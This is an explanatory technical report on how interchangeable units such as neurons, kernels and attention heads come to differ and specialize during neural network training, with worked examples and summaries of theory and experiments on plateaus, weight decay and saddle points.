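# Symmetry breaking among interchangeable units during neural network training

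## What are interchangeable units, and what does it mean for their symmetry to break?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest (the gradient) and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Most networks consist of layers, and most layers consist of many parts that share one form but have separate weights, such as the neurons of a plain layer, the kernels of an image network, or the attention heads of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models). In this report, a *unit* is any such part.

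Before training, nothing in the architecture distinguishes one unit in a layer from another, but by the end of training the units usually do different jobs. Symmetry breaking is the process by which units that started alike, or differed only randomly, come to have distinct weights. It matters to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu et al., 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), because findings in that field often concern single units, whose jobs may be accidents of one training run.

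### A layer as a sum

A layer with H units computes

f(x) = v₁φ(x; u₁) + v₂φ(x; u₂) + … + v_H φ(x; u_H).

Here x is the input. The incoming weights uᵢ determine how unit i responds to x, and the outgoing weights vᵢ determine what that response contributes to the next layer. The function φ is the same for every unit. For a plain neuron it is σ(w·x + b), a fixed nonlinear function of a weighted sum plus a constant. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the symmetry in this form. If units 1 and 2 swap both their incoming and outgoing weights, two terms of the sum change places and f(x) stays the same for every x. This is permutation symmetry. Swapping only the incoming weights would generally change the function.

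A layer of H units can be ordered in H! ways, so every solution has up to H! equivalent copies, or 120 for a layer of five. It has all H! only if no two units have the same weights, as Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*. If a network has several hidden layers, their counts multiply. In *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) trained 10,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network has up to (32!)², or about 7 × 10⁷⁰, permuted copies. Networks also have other symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For example, with some activation functions, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones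 doesn't change the network's output, but this rescales a single unit rather than exchanging units.

Convolutional kernels fit the same form. A kernel is a small filter that slides over an image and produces one channel of output. The unit is that filter together with the slices of the next layer's filters that take its channel as input, as Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning*.

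A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. An attention head moves information between token positions. Its query and key matrices determine how much each position draws from every other, and its value and output matrices determine what it draws. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes a whole attention layer as a sum over heads, so the query, key and value matrices correspond to u and the output matrix corresponds to v. Heads are interchangeable only as wholes. In a numerical check in *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), moving a single coordinate from one head to another changed the layer's output. In some language models, several heads share keys and values, and any exchange of heads must preserve that sharing.

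Permuted copies can look quite unrelated even though they perform the same computation. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports a test on one block from each of three language models, in which the attention heads of a further-trained variant were shuffled. The cosine similarity between the variant's attention weights and the original's fell from almost exactly 1 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

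### Two neurons that start equal

Suppose a network with one input and two neurons has to compute |x|. Its output is f(x) = v₁φ(u₁x) + v₂φ(u₂x), where φ is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network can compute |x| exactly if one neuron has u = 1 and v = 1 to handle positive inputs, and the other has u = −1 and v = 1 to handle negative ones.

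Take two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. Start both neurons at u = 0.5 and v = 0.4. Then f(1) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 and f(−1) = 0, and the loss is ½(0.6² + 1²) = 0.68. At x = −1 both neurons are silent and contribute no gradient. At x = 1 the error is −0.6, and the chain rule gives, for each neuron alike,

- gradient for v: −0.6 × φ(0.5) = −0.3
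- gradient for u: −0.6 × v × x = −0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = −0.24

With a step size of 0.5, both neurons move to v = 0.55 and u = 0.62. They are still identical, so the next step also changes them in the same way.

| Step | u (both neurons) | v (both neurons) | f(1) | f(−1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.649 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.503 |

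The loss approaches 0.5 but cannot go below it, because two identical rectifiers act as one rectifier with twice the output, and one rectifier cannot produce both arms of |x|.

The same holds for any choice of numbers. Each unit's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which all units share, multiplied by a factor that depends on that unit's own u and v. Units with equal weights therefore receive equal gradients at every step, and their weights stay equal. The settings with equal units form what later sections call an invariant manifold. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) draws the same conclusion for a network whose weights all start at zero, which behaves as though each hidden layer had a single neuron. Training on random batches of data doesn't break the symmetry, since every unit receives the same batch. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*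 (2021) makes this point and adds that dropout, which switches off random units during training, does break it.

The argument holds only if the outgoing weights are equal as well as the incoming ones. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) notes that two neurons that compute the same thing but have different outgoing weights get different gradients, so they stop computing the same thing as training continues.

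### Three things that "symmetry" can mean

It is easy to confuse the symmetry of the loss, the symmetry of the distribution of initial weights, and the symmetry (or lack of it) of one particular set of initial weights.

The loss is symmetric in the sense that L(w) = L(Pw) for every weight setting w and every reordering P of the units. This symmetry comes from the architecture, and training cannot change it. When units specialize, the asymmetry is only in the weights that training reaches.

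The distribution of initial weights is normally symmetric too. Software draws every unit's weights in the same way, so any set of initial weights is as likely as the same set with the units reordered. Statisticians call such quantities exchangeable. Yi and colleagues note that this condition is weaker than independence, because exchangeable units may influence one another as long as they do so evenly.

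A single random draw of the weights does not have this symmetry, because two neurons with weights drawn from a continuous distribution will differ with probability one, if only slightly. In the example above, the neurons started with equal weights. That start was symmetric in every sense, so training could not make them different.

Return to that example, but draw u₁ and u₂ independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and keep both v at 0.4. With small enough steps neither u ever changes sign, so the signs of the draw settle the outcome:

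- u₁ positive, u₂ negative (probability ¼): neuron 1 takes the positive inputs, neuron 2 the negative ones, and the loss goes to zero.
- u₁ negative, u₂ positive (¼): the same function with the neurons exchanged.
- Both positive or both negative (½): the neurons share one side, nothing covers the other, and the loss sticks at 0.5.

Each neuron has the same chance of taking the positive side, and yet in any run that succeeds exactly one of them does.

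The same reasoning holds for large networks and long training, because reordering the units before training gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of data. The property extends to Adam, the most common refinement of that method, though probably not to optimizers that are themselves learned. So for every start from which unit 3 ends up in some role, there is an equally probable start, with units 3 and 7 exchanged, from which unit 7 does. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) describes a unit's index as "an arbitrary labeling". If exactly one of twelve heads in a layer takes the role, each has a one in twelve chance of being that head.

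This evenness is a property of the distribution over all possible runs. It can't be seen in any one trained network, and, as Piven and colleagues remark, a finite collection of networks need not show it either. Their 10,000 digit classifiers could hardly show it, because there are some 10⁷⁰ possible orderings. The evenness also applies only within a layer. Heads in layer 2 and layer 5 are not interchangeable, and symmetry does not determine which layer a role will appear in.

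### Units that differ and units that specialize

Suppose the draw in the example is u₁ = 0.2 and u₂ = 0.9. The neurons start and end with different weights, so their symmetry is broken in the ordinary sense. But both respond only to positive inputs, and the network does no better than one neuron would. Specialization also requires the units to align with different useful features of the task.

Testing for that requires knowing what the useful features are, so theorists often use a teacher–student setup, in which a student network learns from labels produced by a known teacher network. In the |x| task, for example, the teacher has two neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1. Brea and colleagues used a teacher with five rectifier neurons to label a thousand random points in the plane. A student with five neurons can reproduce that teacher's outputs perfectly in 120 ways, and for each way we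 know which teacher neuron every student neuron should match.

The measure used here is the overlap, which is the inner product between a unit's weight vector and a feature direction, or between the weight vectors of two units. A student neuron with u = 0.62 has overlap 0.62 with the first teacher neuron of the |x| task and −0.62 with the second. In high dimensions, a randomly drawn vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so its overlap with a feature starts close to zero (relative to the lengths of the vectors), and growth away from zero is a sign of learning.

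Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, use overlaps to distinguish heads that specialize from heads that only differ. In one version of their model, two attention heads must retrieve an informative token from tokens of pure noise. The informative token's signal has two components, one along a direction that stays the same and one along a direction whose sign flips at random from sequence to sequence. Two identical heads can use the constant direction, but to use the flipping one, the heads must divide the signs between them. Three states are possible.

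| State | Overlaps with the constant feature | Overlaps with the flipping feature | Distance between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | equal and positive | both zero | zero |
| Different but unspecialized | equal and positive | both zero | positive |
| Specialized | equal and positive | opposite and nonzero | positive |

In the middle state, the heads differ because each has fitted chance fluctuations in the training data, along directions unrelated to either feature. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns would see two distinct heads and might well conclude that they do different jobs.

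A real language model has no teacher, so researchers identify roles from behaviour. They often describe two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head, which some papers call a 1-back head, attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, after "Ada Lovelace … Ada", it makes "Lovelace" more likely.

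### What one might want to predict

Training often passes through a plateau, where the loss hardly falls, before units specialize. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse this in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, using the same retrieval task. All heads first align with the constant direction and only later separate along the flipping direction. How long they take to separate varies from run to run with the initial overlaps, and the researchers had to put the actual starting values into their equations to match their simulations.

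Before the random choices in a training run are made, every unit in a layer is equally likely to take a given role, because of symmetry. Predicting which unit will take that role any better than this requires information specific to the run. In practice, that means the seed, the number that fixes those random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data.

Runs can differ in which roles appear, as well as in which neuron takes each role. In the |x| example, two runs that differ only by an exchange of the neurons reach the same solution under different labels. A run that ends with both neurons on the positive side learns a different and worse function, and relabelling the neurons cannot turn it into the first solution.

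## What makes identical units start to differ?

Gradient descent alone never separates two identical units, so something else must first make them differ. In ordinary training, the random initial weights do this, but researchers have also trained networks without random initialization, and those experiments show which other differences are enough to separate the units.

### Random initial weights

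Random initialization makes all units differ before the first training step. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), independent runs often learn nearly the same set of features in a layer, but the initialization determines which neuron learns which feature.

The units need to start out different, but the differences need not be random. Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start*, set the weight from input j to neuron i to

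a · sin(2πij/n + 2πi/m),

where n is the number of inputs, m is the number of neurons and a fixes the overall scale. Each neuron gets its own wave, and every run starts from exactly the same weights. Image networks and language models trained well from this start, with final accuracy 4.9% higher on average than with the usual random schemes. One side effect is that the neurons in a layer no longer have equal chances of taking a role, because neuron 7 begins with the same weights every time.

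Random weights make units different but not equally useful. In a vision transformer that Fernández-Hernández and colleagues examined, about half of the randomly initialized neurons in one layer were active on more than 80% or fewer than 20% of inputs. With sinusoidal initialization, 0.2% of the neurons were.

In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry tested how large the first difference must be, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave groups of neurons the same incoming weights but random outgoing weights. The copies therefore received different gradients, but test accuracy still fell as the number of distinct neurons fell. In some cases the network did worse with the copies than without them. Adding a little independent noise to each copy's incoming weights removed most of the harm.

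### Rounding errors and dropout

The same researchers then built ConstNet, an image network in which all channels of a layer start identical. Its first layer averages the colours of the image and copies the result to every channel. Nearly all later weights start at zero. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the image past them. The researchers trained ConstNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

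| Initial channels | Source of the first difference | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Initial weights | 95.40% |
| Identical | Rounding errors and 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| Identical | Rounding errors only | 95.37% |
| Identical | None | 24.79% |

The rounding errors came from the graphics processor. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and by default the processor's order varied unpredictably. As a result, two channels that should have received the same update received very slightly different ones. These differences were enough for the network to match the result of a random start. When the researchers forced the processor to use a fixed order, the network scored little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

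In almost all layers, the channels of the trained networks were about equally correlated with one another however they had started. So in this network the first difference triggered the divergence, but its size had little effect on how diverse the channels became.

However, rounding errors do not reliably break the symmetry. When Blumenfeld and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 300, the channels took too long to separate in about a third of the runs. On another model of graphics card, more than half of the runs ended below 80% accuracy. With 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, average accuracy was only 38.61%.

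Dropout is more reliable, because two copies receive different gradients whenever it drops only one of them. Dropping 0.1% of units raised the 16-bit result to 94.58%. But dropout can only separate units in the layers where it is applied, and standard setups leave out the first convolutional layer. With 1% dropout as the only source of difference, accuracy stayed more than a percentage point lower than with a random start. Applying dropout to every layer eliminated this difference in accuracy.

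### The difference has to reach other layers

A small difference in one layer helps little if the next layer erases it. Blumenfeld and colleagues showed this with a second network, LeakyNet, whose 13 convolutional layers can each start in one of two ways. An identity layer passes every channel on unchanged, and an averaging layer replaces every channel with the mean of all channels. While the channels are identical, both kinds of layer give the same output, so all versions of the network compute the same function before training.

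Once rounding errors have made the channels slightly unequal, an identity layer preserves the deviations, while an averaging layer makes the channels equal again by giving each one the mean deviation. If the deviations are independent, this mean is also smaller than a typical individual deviation by a factor of about √n for n channels.

| Identity layers | Averaging layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
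| 13 | 0 | 94.05% |
| 12 | 1 | 94.34% |
| 10 | 3 | 93.47% |
| 8 | 5 | 87.85% |
| 6 | 7 | 44.89% |
| 0 | 13 | 29.77% |

The same network with random weights reached 95.57%. A few averaging layers did almost no harm, because their weights also change during training and soon stop averaging exactly. With seven or more averaging layers, the differences between units shrank faster than training could amplify them.

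### Random batches cannot separate identical units

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proves that identical neurons stay identical under stochastic gradient descent, whatever the batch size, learning rate or sequence of batches.

More elaborate optimizers don't make identical units differ either. Engineers run into this problem when they widen a language model partway through training by copying some of its units. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, found that the copies stay identical under AdamW and Muon, two optimizers for large models, and so add nothing new. They doubled the width of the experts in a 2.5-billion-parameter model halfway through its training. Copying both the incoming and outgoing weights led to a clearly worse final loss than the other ways of filling in the new weights, such as drawing one side at random.

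Yu and colleagues copied the weights exactly but changed how the optimizer updates them. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients. They cleared these averages for the new units only and gave those units their own learning-rate schedule, so equal gradients produced unequal steps. Doubling a model's width this way took up to 35% less compute than training the wide model from scratch. A simpler remedy is to add a little random noise to the copies, which *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) treats as optional.

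### Weight decay pulls units together

Units that differ can also become alike again. One cause is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. It adds γ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all weights and γ sets the penalty's strength.

Take two units with weight vectors a and b, each made up of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and replace both by their average m = (a + b)/2. The sum of squares falls by ½‖a − b‖². Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, used this fact to prove that for any two interchangeable units, strong enough weight decay makes the averaged pair better than the original one. Writing L for the loss without weight decay, the averaged pair wins if

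γ > 2 [L(m, m) − L(a, b)] / ‖a − b‖².

The bracket is the amount by which the loss rises when the units are replaced by their average. In the |x| example, the two specialized neurons have (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (0, 1), which outputs zero everywhere, so L rises from 0 to 1. Since ‖a − b‖² = 4, averaging lowers the regularized loss only if γ exceeds 0.5, which is hundreds of times the weight decay of 0.001 in Ziyin's main experiment. At ordinary strengths, weight decay can therefore remove mainly those differences that do little for the task.

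### Gradient noise can do the same

Random batches can't separate identical units, but they can merge units that are nearly identical. One training step multiplies the small distance between two such units by about 1 − λh, where λ is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss along the direction that separates the units. The value of h varies from batch to batch, and weight decay increases it. If h is negative on average, gradient descent on the full data set drives the units apart.

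With random batches, however, the factors multiply, so the long-run outcome depends on the average of their logarithms. Ziyin showed that the units merge if

E[log |1 − λh|] < 0, which is roughly λ > −2E[h] / E[h²],

where E stands for the average over batches. Suppose that h is −1.2 on half of the batches and +1 on the other half. The average is −0.1, so full-batch training separates the units. With a learning rate of 0.1, one batch of each kind multiplies s by 1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008, and the units still drift apart. With a learning rate of 0.5, the product is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and they merge. The changeover comes at a learning rate of one sixth. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network changes much more slowly than s does.

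Chen and colleagues had found a condition of the same form a year earlier by treating training as a continuous random process. In one dimension, equal weights attract the process if the curvature of the loss plus a noise term is positive. The noise term grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. In many dimensions, they could prove only a sufficient condition.

### Merged neurons in trained networks

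Both effects show up in standard image networks. Ziyin trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and recorded the activity of 128 neurons near the output on 2,000 test images. With weight decay of 0.001, the neurons fell into blocks whose members responded almost alike, while such blocks were rare without weight decay. This is only indirect evidence that whole units had merged, because the experiment measured activity, and two neurons can respond alike while having different outgoing weights.

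In several layers of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, Chen and colleagues found large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons, as the theory predicts. Changing the batch size had a more complicated effect, which the ratio of learning rate to batch size does not explain.

Losing distinct neurons may even be useful. In the same study, networks that trained longer at a high learning rate ended up with fewer distinct neurons and reached higher test accuracy once the rate dropped. The researchers explain this with a linear model, in which gradient noise prevents the network from learning the weakest patterns in the data, which are often just noise. In the deep networks, though, the evidence is a correlation, and longer training at a high learning rate may improve accuracy for other reasons.

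Later work tried to remove the attraction altogether. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) add a small, fixed random vector to the weights and apply weight decay only to the trainable part. Weight decay then pulls each unit towards its own random point instead of pulling all units towards zero. They tested this on a network with some initially identical neurons. Under ordinary training, with either stochastic gradient descent or Adam, networks with more of these neurons got stuck at a higher loss. With the change, the number of initially identical neurons no longer affected the final loss.

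The change did not significantly affect the accuracy of a normally initialized ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as long as the random vector was small. So merging probably does little harm when a network learns a single task from a random start. It does more harm when a network learns one task after another, because units that merged during an early task cannot separate again for a later one. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small image network on ten tasks in sequence, each using handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled differently. The ordinary network's features collapsed onto fewer and fewer dimensions and its accuracy fell, while the modified network kept most of its feature dimensions and accuracy.

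### Large and small initial weights

Units that differ from the start and don't merge may still fail to specialize. Whether they specialize depends largely on the size of their initial weights. Suppose one unit contributes v · u to the output, and training has to raise this product by 1. If u and v both start at 10, each needs to grow by only 0.5%, but if both start at 0.1, each needs to grow about tenfold.

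In a network with large initial weights, every unit stays close to its random start. The network learns by slightly adjusting a fixed collection of random features, which theorists call lazy training. The differences between its units come from the random initialization, not the task. With small initial weights, the units have to change a great deal, and the data determine the direction in which they grow. This is called the rich or feature-learning regime, where units can specialize.

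Small initial weights are also close to one another, so the network starts near the state in which all units are equal. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, trained such a network in a teacher–student setup. The loss fell fastest around the moments when pairs of neurons moved apart and stayed nearly level in between.

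They also point out that training near this state cannot be lazy, because lazy training requires the output to change in proportion to small changes in the weights. If two equal units move apart by equal amounts in opposite directions, reversing the directions swaps the units and gives the same output. The output therefore depends on the square of the separation, so it cannot change in proportion to the separation. For example, Blumenfeld and colleagues calculated that a simple version of ConstNet would be no better than a linear classifier in the lazy regime, and a linear classifier could never reach 95% on CIFAR-10.

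### Balance between incoming and outgoing weights

Two networks with weights of similar overall size can differ in how that size is divided between layers. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues studied this in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), using a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output. Both neurons can learn the task, and they compete to do so. The researchers call the network specialized if one neuron learns everything before the other has begun. This is narrower than the usual meaning, in which units take on different features.

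For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight h, they define the imbalance as

λ = h² − ‖w‖²

(here λ is not a learning rate). Training with small steps never changes λ, because gradient descent increases h² and ‖w‖² at the same rate. The starting value therefore applies for the whole run. The speed at which a neuron learns depends on

k = √(4s² + λ²),

where s is the strength of the relation between input and output that remains to be learned. With s = 1, a balanced neuron has k = 2 and a neuron with λ = 3 has k ≈ 3.6.

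As the faster neuron learns, it leaves less for the slower one to fit, so s shrinks and the slower neuron slows down further. If the first neuron is much more imbalanced than the second, the second never learns much. If both are similarly imbalanced, they share the task. The formulas hold only if each neuron's incoming weights line up with the relevant direction in the data early on, and the analysis covers only neurons whose outgoing weights are larger than their incoming ones.

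They next gave the neurons nonlinear activation functions and trained two of them to imitate a teacher network with one neuron. They set the initial outgoing weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, so that r controls their size and θ controls how unequal they are. At θ = 0 one neuron has all the outgoing weight, and at θ = 45° the two are equal. They varied r, θ and the size of the incoming weights, and measured how evenly the trained neurons shared the work. The inequality of the initial outgoing weights had the strongest effect, although the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights also mattered.

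The activation function does not alone determine whether units specialize, though it may make one outcome more common. Goldt and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it matters most, because networks with sigmoidal (S-shaped) functions specialized in their experiments and networks with rectifiers did not. Jarvis and colleagues later chose initial weights that produced the reverse, a specialized rectifier network and an unspecialized sigmoidal one.

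The researchers also tested the idea on a larger network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They made the initial weights of the encoder's early layers smaller and those of its last layer correspondingly larger. The compressed numbers then corresponded more closely to separate properties of the pictured scene, while reconstruction quality hardly changed. They describe this result as preliminary support for the idea.

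### Consequences for learning a second task

A network that learns a second task usually gets worse at the first. Earlier studies had found that this forgetting is often worst when the tasks are moderately similar, rather than when they are least similar. Jarvis and colleagues traced this pattern to specialization, using a two-neuron student network that learns from one teacher network and then from another.

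If the student specialized on the first task, one of its two neurons is spare. When the second task is very different, the spare neuron learns it and the first neuron stays mostly unchanged. When the tasks are nearly the same, the student reuses the first neuron, which causes little forgetting. Forgetting is greatest when the tasks are moderately similar, because the student reuses the first neuron for a task that doesn't quite fit. If the student did not specialize, both neurons encode the first task and learning the second task changes both, so forgetting decreases steadily as the tasks become more similar. Large and unequal initial outgoing weights for the second task can produce this steady decrease even after the student has specialized. Experiments with handwritten digits gave similar patterns.

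Specialization also affects elastic weight consolidation, a remedy for forgetting that estimates how important each weight was for the first task and penalizes changes to the important ones. In a specialized student, the penalty protects the neuron in use and leaves the spare one free, and the student did well on both tasks for a range of penalty strengths. In an unspecialized student, both neurons are equally important, so a strong penalty kept the student from learning the second task and a weak one let it forget the first. No tested strength avoided both problems.

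## Why does training stall before units specialize?

Random initial weights make units different, but gradient descent often begins by making them more alike. Early in training, the same kind of change usually reduces the error fastest for every unit, so the units all learn roughly the same thing. The loss falls as far as it can while the units are this similar, then hardly changes until they begin to learn different things.

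### The soft committee machine

In 1995, Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, described this process exactly for a simple network called the soft committee machine. The student network computes

f(x) = g(w₁·x) + g(w₂·x) + … + g(w_K·x),

where g is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. All outgoing weights stay at 1, so the student learns only the incoming weight vectors w₁ to w_K. The teacher has the same form, and in the main case it also has K units. Its weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each input consists of N independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The student takes one gradient step on each example and never sees it again.

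With three units and 1,000 inputs, the student has 3,000 weights, but its error depends on only 15 numbers. These are the nine overlaps between student and teacher units, the three overlaps between different student units, and the three squared lengths of the student vectors. When the number of inputs, N, is large, the random effects of single examples average out, and these 15 numbers follow ordinary differential equations. Time in these equations is α, the number of examples divided by N.

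Saad and Solla solved the equations for three units from an almost symmetric start, with student–teacher overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹². The student quickly reached a state in which every student unit was equally aligned with every teacher unit. For small learning rates, the values in this state are

- overlap between any student unit and any teacher unit: 1/√(K(2K − 1)), or 0.26 for K = 3
- overlap between any two student units, and squared length of each: 1/(2K − 1), or 0.2 for K = 3

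All three student vectors then point in the direction of the sum of the teacher vectors, so the student behaves like one unit with three times the output. This is a fairly good solution. The error on this plateau, defined as half the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs, is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero.

At ordinary learning rates, the student vectors on the plateau differ slightly because each keeps a part that is perpendicular to all the teacher vectors, and these parts are unrelated across units. They slightly raise the error. The units therefore differ without having specialized, like the attention heads in the work of Catteau and colleagues that had only fitted chance fluctuations.

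The student leaves the plateau when each of its units starts to overlap more with one teacher unit than with the others. If that overlap rises by r, the student unit's overlap with each of the other teacher units falls by r/(K − 1). To first order, this change does not affect the error, so the loss stays level while the symmetry is already breaking. The student units become less similar to one another only later. The error then falls to zero, and each student unit matches a different teacher unit.

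In this example, all student units leave the plateau together because the teacher units are equally important. If some teacher units matter more than others, the student units specialize one after another, learning to match the most important teacher unit first.

### How long a plateau lasts

Near the symmetric state, a small deviation grows in proportion to its size. If it starts at ε and grows at rate λ, then at time t it is

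δ(t) = ε · exp(λt).

It becomes visible when δ is about 1. Setting δ(t) = 1 and taking logarithms gives the escape time:

t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(1/ε).

For the soft committee machine, Saad and Solla's analysis gives

λ = 2Kη / (π · √(2K − 1) · (2K + 1)^(3/2)),

where η is the learning rate. With K = 3 and η = 0.1, λ is about 0.0046, which leads to these escape times:

| Initial deviation ε | ln(1/ε) | Escape time α |
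|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | about 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | about 6,000 |

The second deviation is ten billion times smaller, but escape takes only six times as long. The first deviation is typical of random weights with N = 10,000 inputs, because random overlaps are of order 1/√N. With that many inputs, an escape time of 1,000 means ten million examples. These estimates are rough because they leave out the time the student takes to reach the plateau and treat growth as exponential even when the deviation is large.

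The length of the plateau depends more on the growth rate λ than on the initial deviation. Doubling the learning rate halves the plateau, but with three units, the student can no longer converge to the correct solution above a learning rate of roughly 1.8. With many units, λ approaches η/(2πK), so doubling the number of units roughly doubles the time they take to separate.

### Similar teacher units and other learning rules

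Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, studied training when the teacher units resemble one another. They used two student units and two teacher units, with an angle κ between the teacher's weight vectors. The length of the plateau scaled roughly as 1/κ³, so halving the angle made it about eight times as long.

Let ψ be the angle between the two student vectors. Near the symmetric state, Inoue and colleagues found that it grows as

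dψ/dα = c · ψ · sin²κ,

where c changes little with κ. When the teacher units are similar, a single direction halfway between them is nearly right for both, and separating the student units gains little. The growth rate alone would lengthen the plateau by about 1/κ², so it does not explain the whole effect. The researchers also expected similar teacher units to draw the student closer to the symmetric state.

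They then tried natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output, where ordinary gradient descent measures how much it changes the weights. Separating two nearly equal units hardly changes the output, so this method takes large steps in that direction. The angle now grows as

dψ/dα = 2η · tan²(κ/2) / ψ,

which is fastest when the units are most alike. Solving this equation gives ψ² = ψ₀² + 4ηα · tan²(κ/2), so a tiny starting angle ψ₀ makes almost no difference. For small κ, the student vectors reach the teacher's angle at about α = 1/η, however small κ is. In simulations with a low learning rate, the plateau almost disappeared at every angle tested.

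Natural gradient descent is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing the input distribution and inverting a large matrix. When two units are exactly equal, that matrix has no inverse.

In *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Vicente and Caticha (1997) looked for the rule that reduces the error most with each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, their rule greatly shortened the plateau by lengthening the student's weight vectors and pushing them in opposing directions. But the rule depends on quantities that are normally unavailable to the student, such as its overlaps with the teacher.

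The analysis also helps explain why the plateau exists. Until the data indicate that the units should differ, a student learns fastest if its two units act as one. But a student whose units acted perfectly as one would never leave the plateau, because it would suppress the small differences between them that later have to grow.

### Saddle points inherited from narrower networks

The gradient vanishes on the plateau because a wide network inherits the zero-gradient points of narrower ones. Fukumizu and Amari discovered this in 2000 for networks with one hidden layer. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extended the result to convolutional kernels and attention heads.

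There are four ways to add a unit to a narrow network whose gradient is zero so that the output stays the same and the gradient stays zero. Fukumizu and Amari found two of them, and Zhang and colleagues found the other two.

| New unit | Change to existing units | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of unit i, with outgoing weights γvᵢ | vᵢ becomes (1 − γ)vᵢ | any unit |
| Silent unit that gives no response and has v = 0 | none | units that can be silent on every input |
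| Multiple of unit i, with weights a·uᵢ and b·vᵢ | vᵢ becomes (1 − ab)vᵢ | rectifiers (a ≥ 0) and linear units |
| Combination of several units | their outgoing weights change to keep the output the same | linear units |

In each case, every unit's gradient is equal or proportional to one of the narrow network's gradients, which are zero. The plateau of the soft committee machine is an example of copying, in which one unit with outgoing weight 3 becomes three copies, each with outgoing weight 1.

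The |x| task shows why it matters how the unit is added. A single rectifier with u = 1 and v = 1 has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of zero. If we add a second unit by copying the first and splitting its outgoing weight into 0.4 and 0.6, both units have u = 1 and respond only to positive inputs, which is the trap described earlier.

Suppose we add a silent neuron instead, with u = 0 and v = 0. The loss and gradient are the same as before. But if we move the new neuron to u = −0.1 and v = 0.1, it outputs 0.01 at x = −1 and the loss drops to 0.490. The network with u = 0 and v = 0 is therefore at a saddle point, which training can leave.

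Inherited points can be saddles or local minima, but Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that they are saddles under mild conditions. When the team trained networks from small weights, the saddles encountered during training were of the last three kinds in the table.

Points at which two neurons of a layer have merged are very common. Brea and colleagues counted at least 240 of them in a layer of five neurons, twice the number of equivalent solutions. At each one, outgoing weight can shift between the two merged neurons without changing the output, so the point belongs to a region of zero gradient.

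The merging also allows any other neurons in the layer to change places without changing the loss. Shifting all of the merged pair's outgoing weight onto one neuron leaves the other with none, so its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. They can then be set to match a third neuron's, and the third neuron's outgoing weight can be shifted onto the copy, which frees the third neuron's incoming weights in turn. Repeating this step can put the neurons in any order.

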